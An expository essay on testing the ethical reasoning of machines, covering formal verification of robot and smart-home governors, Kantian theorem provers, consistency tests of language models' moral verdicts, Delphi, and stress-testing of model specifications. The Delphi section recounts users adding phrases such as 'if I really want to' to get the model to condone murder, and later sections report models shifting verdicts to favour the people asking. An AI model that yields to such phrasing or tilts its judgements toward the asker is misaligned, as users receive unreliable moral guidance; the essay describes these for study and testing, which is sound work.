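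Juno's designers could not agree on a solution. Dennis and Fisher were coming to favour treating the use of resources as a further consequence of the lights being on. The lights would then be worth 0 and the electricity they use −1. Nothing in the model depends on the electricity use, so the harm is no longer a means to anything. This repairs two of the three failures. The program still has no intended consequence with positive value, because safety is not listed among the evacuation's intended consequences. That omission would block even a daytime evacuation, which needs no lights. Adding safety to the list removes the last failure under the English wording of the second condition, which allows intended consequences worth zero. The printed formula requires each one to be worth more than zero, so "people leave the house", which is worth 0, would still block the evacuation.

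The repair also depends on a debatable choice. A lamp shines only when current flows through it, so another designer could reasonably put the electricity before the light. Using electricity would then be a means again and the house would not evacuate, so two accurate descriptions of the same house would give opposite verdicts. A designer could instead change the principle to allow a trivial harm as a means to a great good. The condition currently has no threshold, so a harm of a thousandth of a point would be enough to forbid saving a million people.

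Some designers hope to avoid such checks by having the people affected approve a system's values before anyone uses it. If the program then follows those values, it is supposedly correct by construction. Dennis and Fisher offer the smart home as a counterexample. Every line of the model looks like common sense, and many people would have approved it without noticing what it implied.

### Checking the program and checking the rules

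The smart home's program applied the doctrine correctly, but the result was still absurd. Dennis and Fisher therefore distinguish two kinds of property. The first kind shows that a program implements its ethical theory correctly, usually because it always chooses the least bad option by the theory's standards. The second shows that the designers chose the right rules, by checking the verdict in scenarios where the designers already know what it should be. "Always evacuate in a fire, by day or night" is of the second kind and amounts to an acceptability test over every case in the model.

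Their example of checking an implementation is the robot that Bremner and colleagues built to protect a person moving among dangerous places. One part of its software proposes points where the robot could intercept the person, and a simulator predicts what would happen at each. A "governor" then ranks the proposals by Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. In order of priority, the laws require a robot not to injure a human or let one come to harm through inaction, to obey orders, and to protect itself. The researchers chose these laws because they are simple and well known, not as a workable code of ethics.

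To check the governor, they disconnected it from the rest of the robot and gave it every possible comparison between two or three proposals. Under each of the three laws, one proposal could be better than, worse than or as good as another. Two proposals give 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations. Three proposals form three pairs, so they give at most 3<sup>9</sup> = 19,683 combinations. The model checker confirmed, for instance, that whenever the governor chose a proposal that violated the third law, every alternative violated the first or second.

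The check showed that the governor followed the laws' order of priority. Dennis and Fisher stress that this does not mean anyone should want a robot to follow Asimov's laws. The laws do not settle what to do when two people are in danger and the robot can save only one. The check also took the simulator's comparisons as given. If the simulator wrongly predicts that the person will turn left, the governor will still choose among the proposed actions as the laws require, but none of those actions will help.

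Dennis and Fisher illustrate the choice of rules with an uncrewed aircraft that has to make an emergency landing. Its rules rank harm to people as worst, followed by harm to animals, damage to itself and damage to property. The possible landing places are a field with power lines, a field full of people, an empty public road and an empty field, which gives 15 combinations with at least one place available. The check confirmed that the aircraft would land on the road only if no empty field was available. It could cover every case because the researchers had fixed the four places and what would happen at each of them.

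A property can also be weaker than it sounds. Dennis and colleagues proved that two versions of Juno satisfy the rule "always, if the agent believes there is a fire, it eventually attempts to evacuate the house". The proof covers every sequence of changes between the situations in the model, such as day, night and fire. But if a broken smoke detector keeps the agent from forming that belief, the agent satisfies the rule without attempting an evacuation. The rule also sets no deadline and doesn't require the attempt to succeed.

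One of these versions was utilitarian. The other used Kant's principle that nobody may treat a person merely as a means, which Lindner and Bentzen had turned into software in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018). The Kantian version will switch on a games console to keep the children quiet while a parent wraps presents, because the children benefit from the presents, but it won't do so to let the parent watch television. Since the principle only rules out options, this version cannot choose among those that remain. On a quiet evening it would be as likely to evacuate the house as to turn on the lights, so the researchers had the utilitarian version make the final choice.

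*Formal Raising* (2026) cites another study of this kind, in which Ghosh and Smith classify a drone's actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden and check its behaviour as the surroundings change. All these systems have explicit rules to reason about. Dennis and Fisher thought in 2024 that verifying a procedure learned purely from data might be beyond existing methods, though the same tools can check any explicit rules that a program learns. Where there are no explicit rules, testers have to sample the program's behaviour, as they do when they look for contradictions in language models. In *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), Charisi, Dennis and colleagues suggest choosing the samples systematically to cover a wide range of practical situations.

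### Kant's consistency test

Kant also proposed a moral principle that is a consistency test. According to his Formula of Universal Law, people should act only on maxims that they can at the same time will to become universal laws. A maxim is a principle that someone acts on, such as "when I need money, I will falsely promise to repay a loan". If everyone acted on this maxim, lenders would stop believing such promises, and nobody could get money that way. Kant concludes that acting on the maxim is wrong because it could not work as a universal law.

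The test attracts programmers because it seems to need no list of forbidden acts, but it gives some well-known wrong answers. On one reading, it forbids only maxims that would be impossible to act on if everybody acted on them. False promises depend on a convention that could collapse if everybody made them, but killing doesn't depend on such a convention. The test therefore permits a mother to kill her crying child to get some sleep, because she could still do it if all mothers did.

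On Korsgaard's reading, the test is instead whether the maxim would still achieve its purpose if everyone acted on it. The mother wants to sleep safely, but in a world where mothers killed crying children, her own mother might have killed her. This correctly rules out the killing, but for a strange reason, since it depends on the danger to the mother and not on what she does to the child.

The test can also forbid something most people think is right. A murderer comes to your door and asks whether his intended victim is at home. You want to lie, but if everyone lied to murderers, murderers would stop believing them and search the house anyway. Korsgaard replied that this murderer hides his purpose and assumes you do not know it, so he would still believe you. She accepted that her argument fails if he announces his plan, and held that you should then refuse to answer. That will not satisfy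 anyone who thinks you should lie if silence would give the victim away.

A person can also tailor a maxim to pass the universal law test. Consider "when my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money". So few people have that name that lenders would go on trusting borrowers even if every John Doe lied. Rejecting this maxim because a name has no moral relevance requires somebody to judge which details are relevant, as with invariance tests. The universal law test was supposed to make such judgements unnecessary.

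### A theorem prover for Kant

Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, implemented Korsgaard's reading of Kant in Isabelle, a theorem prover, partly to make verdicts traceable to principles. An early version of Delphi, a language model for everyday morality, had approved of genocide if it made everyone happy, and nobody could identify the principle responsible.

In Singh's system, a maxim consists of circumstances, an act and a goal. A person wills the maxim if they perform the act whenever the circumstances hold. The maxim is effective if the goal comes about when, and only when, the person wills the maxim. A maxim is prohibited if it would stop being effective once everyone willed it. Singh added this principle to an existing logic of obligation, using about 100 lines of code. A countermodel finder used an imaginary world containing one person to show that the principle did not already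 follow from that logic. It then found a small world in which all the axioms held, so adding the principle had not made the logic inconsistent.

The principle was consistent only because Singh had restricted it to well-formed maxims. She found that it produces a contradiction if it also applies to badly formed ones, whose circumstances already contain the act or the goal, such as "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast". Prohibiting this maxim, for instance, would require somebody who is eating breakfast not to be eating breakfast, and the underlying logic does not allow obligations that nobody could meet. Singh had not found this restriction discussed in the philosophical literature, but she argued that it makes sense because such a maxim gives nobody any guidance about what to do.

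With the restriction in place, the system proved that lying is wrong but joking is permissible. Both involve saying something false, but only the liar needs someone to believe it. The proof about lying assumes that if everyone lied about something, nobody would believe statements about it.

The system also found it permissible to lie to the murderer at the door, but it did not reproduce Korsgaard's reasoning. Singh supplied assumptions about what the murderer believes, but she explains in a code comment that they are too weak to produce a prohibition and that the proof does not use them. The system therefore permitted the lie because it had no fact that would make the lie self-defeating. A machine that has too little information about an act's effects could permit a harmful act in the same way.

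Singh compared her system with two alternatives on eight tests, and hers passed all eight. The original logic without any Kantian principle failed all of them. A formalisation that Moshe Kroy published in 1976 passed two, because it added something to the logic and made obligations apply to everyone equally. It failed to rule out contradictory obligations and could not show that false promises or violence are wrong.

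This is less impressive than it sounds, because Singh chose the tests and used them while developing the system. One of them checks whether a formalisation represents maxims properly, which neither alternative tries to do. The tests mostly measure faithfulness to Kant, so a faithful version of a mistaken theory could also score eight. They also do not cover tailoring, a limitation Singh acknowledges, and John Doe's maxim still passes.

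### Removing names and circumstances

*Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, 2026) deals with tailoring by leaving circumstances out of maxims. A maxim in its logic contains only an act and a purpose, such as "Karli will make a false promise to Jan to get money to travel". The logic replaces the names with variables, so that John Doe can't make an exception for people called John Doe. The resulting universal law is "everyone who wants money to travel makes a false promise to somebody".

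To test the maxim, the logic assumes that Karli wills both this law and her own maxim and looks for a contradiction. It also needs some facts about the world:

1. Somebody else wants money to travel.
2. A promise to repay brings in money only if the other person believes it.
3. People believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones.

Under the universal law, the other person who wants to travel makes a false promise. Then nobody believes promises to repay, so Karli's promise cannot get her the money. But in acting on her maxim, she relies on the promise to get her the money. This is a contradiction, so the maxim is impermissible.

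The third fact is untrue, since people break promises every day and lenders still lend. It also makes the universal law unnecessary to the proof. Under it, Karli's own false promise is enough to stop everyone believing promises, so her maxim would contradict itself even if nobody else acted on it. Olson acknowledges that promising survives the occasional broken promise and proposes adding terms such as "few" and "most" to the logic.

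A second proof concerns murdering a rival candidate for a job. If everyone did this, somebody who wanted the job would murder Karli, and she could not keep it. A third proof shows that Karli may not refuse all help to others for the sake of leisure, because everyone sometimes needs help to stay alive, and she has to be alive to want anything.

Olson points out that the logic can permit a surgeon to cut into a willing patient, because the surgeon's purpose is to save a life. But the logic leaves out circumstances, and the patient's consent is one of them. Unless the designer writes consent into the description of the act, the logic will give the same verdict for a patient who has refused the operation.

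Replacing the names in a maxim doesn't stop someone from tailoring its description of the act. Olson notes that "Karli destroys a collection of cells" is a true description of the murder, and that the maxim might pass in this form. Olson therefore concludes that the logic reduces the need for human moral judgement but may not remove it.

### Separating moral premises from facts

The proofs about Karli mix a moral principle with claims about how lenders behave. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, propose a way to separate the two. For each plan of action, an ethical principle yields a "test proposition", a statement that must be true if the plan is ethical. Observation then determines whether the statement is true.

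Suppose somebody plans to steal a watch from a shop because he wants it and can get away with it. Hooker and Kim require that an agent's reasons still hold if everyone acts on them. The proposition to test is therefore that people could still get away with stealing from shops if everyone with those reasons stole. Researchers could ask shop owners what they would do. If the owners would install better security, the proposition is false and the theft is wrong. Similarly, an ambulance driver may not use the siren merely to arrive sooner if other drivers would ignore sirens once every ambulance used them on every trip.

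In the Transplant case, the surgeon's reasons include being able to kill the sixth patient secretly. If every surgeon in that position did the same, people would notice that healthy patients who went in for tests did not come out, and the plan would fail because the killings could not stay secret. Kim and colleagues also have a principle of respect for autonomy, which forbids murder more directly because murder interferes with the victim's own plans.

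This scheme can treat people's opinions as facts. In some places, drivers join a busy road without waiting for a gap, and others expect it and make room. Elsewhere, the same move could cause an accident. A survey of drivers can therefore help show which policy has better results, but the majority's approval does not make a policy right, and the scheme does not infer what people ought to do simply from what they do.

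Dividing the work this way also helps testers find the source of an absurd verdict. If the shop owners' answers were wrong, the designer needs better data. If the answers were right and the verdict is still unacceptable, the fault lies in the principle or in the description of the plan. Kim and colleagues say that a plan should state the most general reasons that the agent takes to justify the act, so the thief's plan mentions an item in a shop rather than a watch. This requirement protects less against tailoring in machines than in humans, because a human John Doe probably does not believe that his name justifies lying, while a machine's reasons are whatever conditions its designers put in the rule.

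One of their examples shows a problem with a principle that data cannot fix. A pedestrian runs in front of a car while another car follows closely behind. Kim and colleagues conclude that the driver must brake. Braking is compatible with the plans of the driver behind, who might avoid a collision, "even if this is improbable", but failing to brake is not compatible with the pedestrian's plans. However, the pedestrian might leap clear, which may also be improbable. If a remote chance is enough in one case, it should be enough in the other, and the principle would then permit both options. The designer could use crash statistics to estimate how likely each escape is, but the principle doesn't specify the level of risk at which endangering somebody becomes wrong.

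## How are language models tested for inconsistent moral verdicts?

A language model contains no list of moral rules that a theorem prover could check, so testers give it cases and examine its answers. People disagree about the right answer to many dilemmas, which leaves testers with no standard for marking the model's answers to them. Dennis, Slavkovik and Quan, in *Benchmarking Machine Ethics*, list the lack of uniquely correct answers as one of four challenges for any benchmark of ethical behaviour. They also think machine ethics has paid too much attention to dilemmas, since many potential users of a household robot care more about whether it would stop a child from falling down the stairs.

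### Testing without an answer key

One dilemma they discuss concerns Hal and Carla, who are both diabetic. Hal has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and needs some urgently to stay alive. Carla keeps insulin in her house, but Hal does not have permission to enter. Is it acceptable for him to break in and take it? A tester who doesn't know can still reword the case and work out how the answers should be related:

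| Rewording | What should happen to the verdict |
|---|---|
| It happens on a rainy Tuesday instead of a sunny Friday | It stays the same |
| The question becomes "Would it be wrong for Hal to break in?" | "Yes" becomes "no" and "no" becomes "yes" |
| Carla has one dose left and will die without it | It may change, but only from "acceptable" to "not acceptable" |

Language models can be tested for inconsistent moral verdicts with what software engineers call metamorphic testing, which means running a program on related inputs and checking that the outputs are related as they should be. The simplest kind is an invariance test, which requires the outputs to be the same. For example, if a model permits Hal to break in and take Carla's insulin on Friday but forbids it on Tuesday, at least one answer is wrong, although the test does not show which. An invariance test cannot use the version in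 which Carla has only one dose left, because that change matters morally. But comparing that version with the original would catch a model that lets Hal take the insulin only when Carla will die without it.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) describes a general form of these tests. Testers choose two relations, P and Q, such that if some inputs satisfy P, the correct answers to them must satisfy Q. For example, P could be "two stories differ only in the day and the weather" and Q "the two verdicts are the same". If the inputs satisfy P but the model's answers violate Q, at least one answer is wrong. Testers must be able to check both relations, but they don't need to know any of the correct answers.

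This reasoning assumes that a correct answer exists. The assumption is safe for chess positions, on which Fluri and colleagues tried the method, but some philosophers would reject it for Hal's dilemma. They could not conclude that either of the model's verdicts was false, though they could still object to a procedure that lets Hal's life depend on the weather.

Fluri and colleagues also tested legal decisions. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, the criminal records of 1,560 suspects and asked whether each should get bail. They also made ten altered versions of each record, for instance by adding earlier crimes or turning a misdemeanour into a felony. A worse record should not help a suspect get bail, even if people disagree about who deserves it. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail on the original record but did not refuse it on a worse one. The test checks only for consistency,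 so a model that refused bail to everyone would pass.

The number of failures testers find depends on how they choose what to change in a case. A second model predicted whether a case involved a violation of the European Convention on Human Rights. Its prediction rarely changed when the researchers paraphrased a randomly chosen fact, but when they paraphrased the fact the model weighted most heavily, the prediction flipped in 50% of the cases where it had originally found no violation.

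Fixing one inconsistency can also leave others unchanged or make them worse. When GPT-4 was prompted to consider each forecasting question together with its opposite, serious conflicts between the two forecasts fell from 10.9% of pairs to 2.9%, but serious conflicts between forecasts for paraphrases of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. A developer who trains a model to pass one of these tests therefore has to run the others again.

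### Delphi

Delphi, a language model for everyday morality, became the best-known early case of public testing after the Allen Institute for AI released it in October 2021. There was no agreed set of correct answers to train it on, so Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, combined five existing datasets into a collection of 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations. Many of the situations came from Reddit forums and an advice column, and paid online workers supplied the judgements. Delphi learned from these judgements to answer "it's good" to "helping a friend" and "it's bad" to "helping a friend spread fake news".

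Jiang and colleagues presented this as a large-scale version of Rawls's 1951 decision procedure. But Rawls accepted only the considered judgements of competent judges, whereas the collection used the workers' judgements as they were.

At its release, Delphi had a reported accuracy of up to 92.1%, which later versions of the paper give as 92.8%. Crowdworkers measured this by marking whether Delphi's answers to 1,000 examples were plausible. GPT-3, a general-purpose model of the time, scored 60.2%. The examples were new to Delphi, but they came from the same collection as its training data. The score therefore showed how well Delphi predicted typical answers to typical questions, and was much weaker evidence of how it would answer unusual ones.

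Users immediately began asking Delphi odd questions. According to *Stealing a giraffe from the zoo?*, a post on the blog AI Weirdness, adding "if I really want to" got Delphi to condone all sorts of crimes, including murder. Adding "without apologizing" made it call almost anything rude, even sitting in a chair or standing perfectly still. The post suggests this is because people usually mention a missing apology only when somebody expected one. That is a sensible guess about how people talk, but it has no bearing on whether standing still is rude.

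In an essay for the Carnegie Council, the philosophers Colin Allen and Brett Karlan reported that Delphi had rated it immoral to violently mash potatoes to feed one's children. That verdict fails an invariance test, since mashing potatoes vigorously harms nobody. When they asked about spending on Christmas presents for one's own children, the verdicts were "reasonable" for $15, "okay" for $15,000 and $15 million, and "wasteful" for $15 billion. These verdicts would pass a consistency test because they never become more favourable as the sum grows, so somebody has to judge independently that $15 million is too much.

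Within days Delphi's website carried a disclaimer, and an updated version no longer gave some of the most laughable answers. The public eventually sent Delphi more than four million queries, far more than a research team could have written.

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) thought the whole task was misguided, and argued in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* that models of this type were "unsafe at any accuracy". The average of a crowd's guesses at an ox's weight can come very close to the truth, but there is no such assurance for an average of moral opinions. Prejudice against Roma people is widespread in much of Europe, and a model trained on typical opinions there could inherit it. A model that returns one verdict per case also has to turn people's disagreement into a single norm, whereas a survey can report the disagreement. Talat and colleagues also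 found that the answer key mixed morality with other subjects. Delphi called it "bad" to drink soy milk with a soy allergy, which is unwise but hardly immoral.

The objection to averaging is strongest if people use such a model as a moral authority. In a later paper, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) describe Delphi more modestly as a system that predicts US participants' moral judgements, and write that it is not ready to guide anyone's daily decisions. Talat and colleagues had already rejected this defence, arguing that an answer such as "it's wrong" is an instruction about what to do, whatever the system's makers call it.

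The 2025 paper also reports a large invariance test, which combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people to make about 8,000 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's answers contradicted 1.3% of them, most often those about poor or homeless people. When the statements said that people *should* have these rights, the rate fell to 0.2%. Some of the original failures may therefore have come from treating a moral claim as a description of the world, in which many people cannot exercise their rights. Retraining Delphi on about 78,000 queries from the public, with crowdworkers correcting the bad answers, roughly halved both rates.

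Jiang and colleagues then built a new system with its own consistency check. It paraphrases a case, splits it into parts and collects Delphi's verdict on each paraphrase and part. It adds verdicts from rules such as "do not kill" and chooses the overall verdict most consistent with them all. Delphi had rated "mass genocide for greater good" as neutral but had rated two paraphrases of it negatively, so the system returned a negative verdict. Its accuracy was 3.7% higher than Delphi's on difficult queries from the public and 2.0% lower on ordinary examples. If Delphi made the same mistake on every paraphrase, only the added rules could catch it.

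### Almost 3,000 everyday conflicts

Delphi's users chose phrases they thought would break it, so their discoveries do not show how often a model fails on ordinary questions. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* measures this more systematically, using 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each post in 11 ways, producing roughly 30,000 altered versions. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B then judged whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault, or said they needed more information.

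The researchers compared each verdict on an altered post with the model's most common verdict in three attempts at the original:

| Type of alteration | Example | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Surface edit | Mention that the weather was warm | 7.5% |
| Persuasion | Add that most people thought the narrator overreacted | 10.8% |
| Point of view | Call the narrator "the main person" instead of "I" | 24.3% |

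Language models can answer the same question differently when asked again, because their word choice is partly random. The researchers attributed most of the effect of surface edits to this noise, because the 7.5% rate for surface edits falls within the 4–13% of original posts on which models failed to give three identical verdicts. But this comparison overstates how much of the effect is noise. A model that gives its usual verdict 90% of the time will fail to give three identical verdicts 27% of the time, though a single new verdict will differ from the usual one only 10% of the time. GPT-4.1's three verdicts differed on just 3.9% of posts, yet surface edits changed 7.3% of its verdicts, so some of the edits probably affected its verdicts.

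The models may have been right to change their verdicts after a few of the edits. One edit deleted the narrator's height and weight from a discussion of body image, and at least three of the four models changed their verdicts. A reader could easily think those facts relevant. Two reviewers checked 100 altered posts and agreed that the central conflict had survived in all of them, but the edits may still have changed the meaning in smaller ways.

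Retelling a story in the third person changed 27.3% of verdicts, and keeping the first person but removing the forum's slang changed 21.3%. Both tended to move verdicts away from blaming one side and towards blaming everyone or no one. The third-person version was the same story with different pronouns, not a separate account from an outsider, which a judge might reasonably trust more. The researchers concede that a retelling can subtly alter how people's intentions come across. They also adapted the instructions to each format, which may account for some of the changes.

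Text added to make a post more persuasive is sometimes relevant evidence about the narrator, such as "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way", but other additions provide very little. In one post, a man asked whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's request for tea with caffeine, since caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models blamed no one. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him. He may sound more stubborn in the second version, but his conduct was the same. Over the whole set, self-defence of this kind raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points, whereas a model that simply flattered its users would have shifted the other way.

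### The format of the question

The researchers also left some posts unaltered and changed how they asked for a verdict. When they asked for the explanation first, 22.8% of verdicts changed. Moving the instructions to the system message, where developers put standing instructions, changed 22.5% of verdicts. It changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts but only 11% of Claude's. Removing the instructions, so that the models gave free-form advice, changed 55.0%. Under the usual format, 38.2% of verdicts put the fault on the narrator alone, compared with 9.2% of the free-form answers.

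The last figure partly reflects the difficulty of classifying advice. A model sorted the free-form answers into the five verdicts, and two people doing the same job agreed only 66.1% of the time. They agreed 88.7% of the time on whether an answer blamed the narrator at all.

The researchers conclude that the format of the question matters more than how the story is told. Their numbers do not quite establish this, because they tested formats on a sample with equal numbers of four verdicts. In the full set, more than half the verdicts blamed the other party, and these were by far the most stable, so the sample had an unusually large share of unstable cases. Still, a designer should worry about any procedure that gives a different verdict on a fifth of these cases when the instructions move to another field, since nothing about the conflict has changed.

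Four models built to reason at length before answering still changed 19.4% of their verdicts in tests that varied the format of the question. Three left readable records of their reasoning, which show that they often rechecked their conclusions. They rechecked most in the cases where verdicts were least stable, probably because those cases were hard.

### Can testers predict which verdicts will change?

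If a designer could identify fragile verdicts in advance, the machine could pass those cases to a person. To look for a warning sign, the researchers gave each model 200 of the original posts, 15 times each, and measured how much its answers varied. Their measure, normalised entropy, is 0 if every answer is the same and 1 if the answers are spread evenly over the five verdicts. Twelve answers of one verdict and three of another would score about 0.31.

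The score was based on 14 of the 15 answers, and the remaining answer was the reference for counting changed verdicts. Otherwise, one stray answer could have raised both the score and the count, creating a false correlation between them. When a model's score was about 0.05, alterations were likely to change 15–25% of its verdicts, compared with 35–55% at a score of 0.4.

Varied answers to the same text are a useful warning that a model's verdicts may be fragile, but a model that answers steadily can still change its verdict when the text changes. The correlation between initial uncertainty and fragility ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek in the main analysis, although the paper's abstract gives a range of 0.37 to 0.71. GPT-4.1 was the steadiest of the four models when it saw the same text repeatedly, yet changes in point of view still altered 17.2% of its verdicts.

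Verdicts of "no one at fault" were also especially likely to change. The paper gives their rate of change as 30.2% in one passage and 54.0% in another, but both are far above the 8.9% for "other party at fault". Cases in which nobody clearly did wrong are often close calls, so a small change may be enough to alter the verdict.

All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may be more consistent. Fluri and colleagues found that more capable systems were more consistent, though the improvement varied. When asked how likely an event was to happen and how likely it was not to, GPT-3.5-turbo gave seriously conflicting answers in 52.6% of pairs and GPT-4 in 10.9%. On a harder test, which checked whether four related probabilities were consistent, the rate fell only from 68.6% for GPT-3.5-turbo to 58.8% for GPT-4. Giving a superhuman chess program eight times as much search reduced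 its inconsistencies by a factor of between 3 and 6.6 but did not eliminate them.

### Translating answers into logic

Changed verdicts are easy to count when a model has to choose a label, but free-form answers are harder to compare because two paragraphs can conflict even if neither contains a plain "yes" or "no". In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) translated such answers into modal logic, which has symbols for what is necessary, possible, obligatory or permitted.

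The researchers used four scenarios. In one, a dying woman with dementia wakes every morning asking for her late husband, and her child says he is at the grocery store. In another, a manager divides a library budget between busy branches and small ones. For each scenario, the researchers wrote three prompts in the spirit of each of three schools of ethics: deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics (doing what a person of good character would do). Three models answered all 36 prompts. Human annotators and Gemini-based software turned the answers into logical statements. The researchers then made pairwise comparisons of each model's three answers for the same scenario and school.

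The highest reported contradiction rate is 78%, from the dementia scenario under deontology, where 7 of 9 pairs conflicted. Across all scenarios and schools, 19 of 108 pairs conflicted, or about 18%. Each model had only three pairs for each combination of scenario and school, so one pair can make a large difference.

The models were also small, and much larger ones may behave differently. In this test, though, the smallest model, Mistral-7B, had the fewest conflicts, with 4 in 36 pairs. GPT-OSS-20B had 5 and Llama-3.1-8B had 10.

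A more serious problem is that the prompts were not morally equivalent. One deontological prompt stressed the duty to tell the truth and asked whether lying to the mother was correct. Another stressed the duty to protect her and asked whether telling the truth was correct. Someone who firmly believed that the comforting lie was right would answer "yes" to the first and "no" to the second because, as with Hal, the questions are about opposite acts. The prompts also drew attention to different duties, so a thoughtful adviser might discuss different considerations in each reply without changing their mind.

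Llama's answers to these two prompts were in fact much alike. Both sympathised with the lie, and both concluded that the matter depended on something. In the first answer it depended on motivations and consequences. In the second it depended on weighing honesty against harm and considering the long-term effects. Write M for the moral correctness of the choice, B for "motivations and consequences are the basis of the decision" and O for an obligation to do the weighing. The translation gives

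M ↔ B and M ↔ O, and therefore B ↔ O.

Nokhiz and colleagues treated this as an inconsistency because B describes a fact and O an obligation, so they differ in meaning. But M, B and O can all be true at once, so the statements do not contradict one another. At most, Llama's output contains two incomplete accounts of what the answer depends on.

In another example, an employee has repeatedly broken company rules but is sorry. Llama first answered that dismissal might be the only correct option if the company valued strict adherence to its policies. Later it answered that the manager should explore alternatives before deciding. These answers conflict only if following the policy means exploring no alternatives, an assumption the researchers added. A manager could look for alternatives, find none and dismiss the employee.

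The library example comes closer to a real contradiction. Llama's first answer was that directing resources to smaller branches was morally correct. Its second was that favouring the busy ones "could be considered morally justifiable", but this was presented as the view of utilitarians, and the answer ended with a recommendation of equal access.

The 78% figure is therefore weak evidence that language models contradict themselves. Translating answers into logic could still be useful if testers asked about the same act each time, repeated every prompt to measure random variation, and counted a contradiction only when a theorem prover showed that the statements could not all be true.

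### Are people more consistent?

Experiments on human judgement offer a rough comparison for designers deciding whether to replace a human adviser with a model. When Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong repeated their dilemmas, 14% of people's answers changed sides, nearly twice the 7.5% of model verdicts that changed after surface edits. Changing "be saved" to "die" also had a larger effect on the philosophers Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested than any retelling of the Reddit posts had on the models.

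These numbers do not show that the models are more consistent than people. The human experiments used different dilemmas and answer scales, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman chose wording that psychologists already knew had strong effects. Participants may also have repeated an answer because they remembered it, whereas each test of a model started afresh. In a fairer experiment, people would judge the same Reddit posts with the same five labels, and some would see the original twice so that researchers could measure how often people change their verdict on an unchanged post.

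Even if models were only as inconsistent as people, their inconsistency could have wider effects, because a popular model advises far more people than any one person does and its errors may all lean the same way. In the tests of question format, 1,715 verdicts changed from implicating the narrator to clearing them, and only 395 changed in the opposite direction. The narrators were the people asking for advice, so a seemingly neutral choice of format would mostly have worked in their favour. They might not notice the influence. Nokhiz and colleagues cite an experiment in which ChatGPT's inconsistent advice on trolley problems changed users' judgements, and the users underestimated how much.

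A human baseline could also help testers decide which alterations are fair. If careful readers changed their verdicts whenever a story was retold in the third person, testers would have reason to check whether the retelling had altered something important. The readers might instead share a bias.

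## How are the written principles of AI systems tested for contradictions?

Some AI companies write a document, generally called a model specification, that describes in ordinary English how they want their language models to behave. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec, and Anthropic's is called a constitution. Both companies use these documents in training. In one method, a model grades answers against the written principles, and training favours the answers with higher grades.

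Testers can treat a model specification as a moral decision procedure and apply it to users' requests, separately from any model trained on it. If two principles require incompatible answers to a request, a model has to break one of them, and if no principle covers the request, it has to guess, however closely it tries to follow the specification.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists full consistency among the rules as an aim. It also calls "Be honest" a good value but "not a complete decision procedure". Honesty can conflict with warmth, for example, so under the Model Spec, models should be polite without telling white lies that amount to flattery and work against the user's interests.

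For other conflicts, the Model Spec has a "chain of command" that gives every rule and instruction a level of authority. A safety rule that no user can override takes priority over a request for help making a bomb, while a user's request to be insulted for fun takes priority over a weaker default against abuse. This ranking works like the priority order among Asimov's laws in the robot governor. It settles conflicts between levels but not between two rules at the same level, and it does not help when nobody can tell whether a rule applies.

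### Generating 410,000 difficult requests

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, searched for such cases on a large scale. They proceeded as follows:

1. They took a list of 3,307 values that earlier researchers had found in Claude's real conversations, and drew 150,000 random pairs.
2. For each pair, a language model wrote a request that forces a trade-off between the two values. It also wrote two variants, each leaning heavily towards one of the values. After the researchers removed refusals and incomplete attempts, over 410,000 requests remained.
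3. Twelve models answered the requests: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI and one each from Google and xAI.
4. For each value, Claude 4 Opus described seven ways of answering, from extreme opposition to the value (0) to extreme support (6). It then matched each model's answer to the closest description.

One request is for a paragraph telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely save 50% on IT costs, with no caveats. Another is for an exciting story about two 14-year-old shoplifters, with no moral lesson.

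To measure disagreement, the researchers calculated the standard deviation of the models' scores on each value and took the larger of the two. Suppose a user writes: "My dad wants to quit his job and sell his paintings. They aren't very good. Write him a birthday card telling him to go for it." The two values are honesty and encouragement, and five models score as follows:

| Value | Scores | Mean | Standard deviation |
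|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 1, 1, 2, 5, 6 | 3 | 2.10 |
| Encouragement | 5, 5, 4, 4, 2 | 4 | 1.10 |

For honesty, the squared distances from the mean are 4, 4, 1, 4 and 9. Their average is 4.4, and the square root of that, about 2.10, is the disagreement score for this request. It is above the researchers' threshold of 1.5 for high disagreement.

With twelve models, a single outlier rarely raises the standard deviation to that threshold. If eleven models score 6 and the other scores 1, the standard deviation is 1.38. The outlier would have to score 0 to raise it above 1.5.

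The researchers judged about 300,000 of the requests distinct enough to count separately. At least two models differed significantly on over 220,000 of these, and most of the models diverged strongly on over 70,000.

### Checking answers against the Model Spec

Models can disagree without breaking a rule, so Zhang and colleagues gave three models the complete Model Spec and asked them to judge answers from the five OpenAI models. Each judge could call an answer compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. The researchers flagged an answer if at least two judges called it non-compliant or ambiguous.

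| Sample of 1,000 requests | At least one of five answers flagged | All five flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The share of requests with all five answers flagged rose from 0.7% in the group where the OpenAI models disagreed least to 9.7% in the group where they disagreed most.

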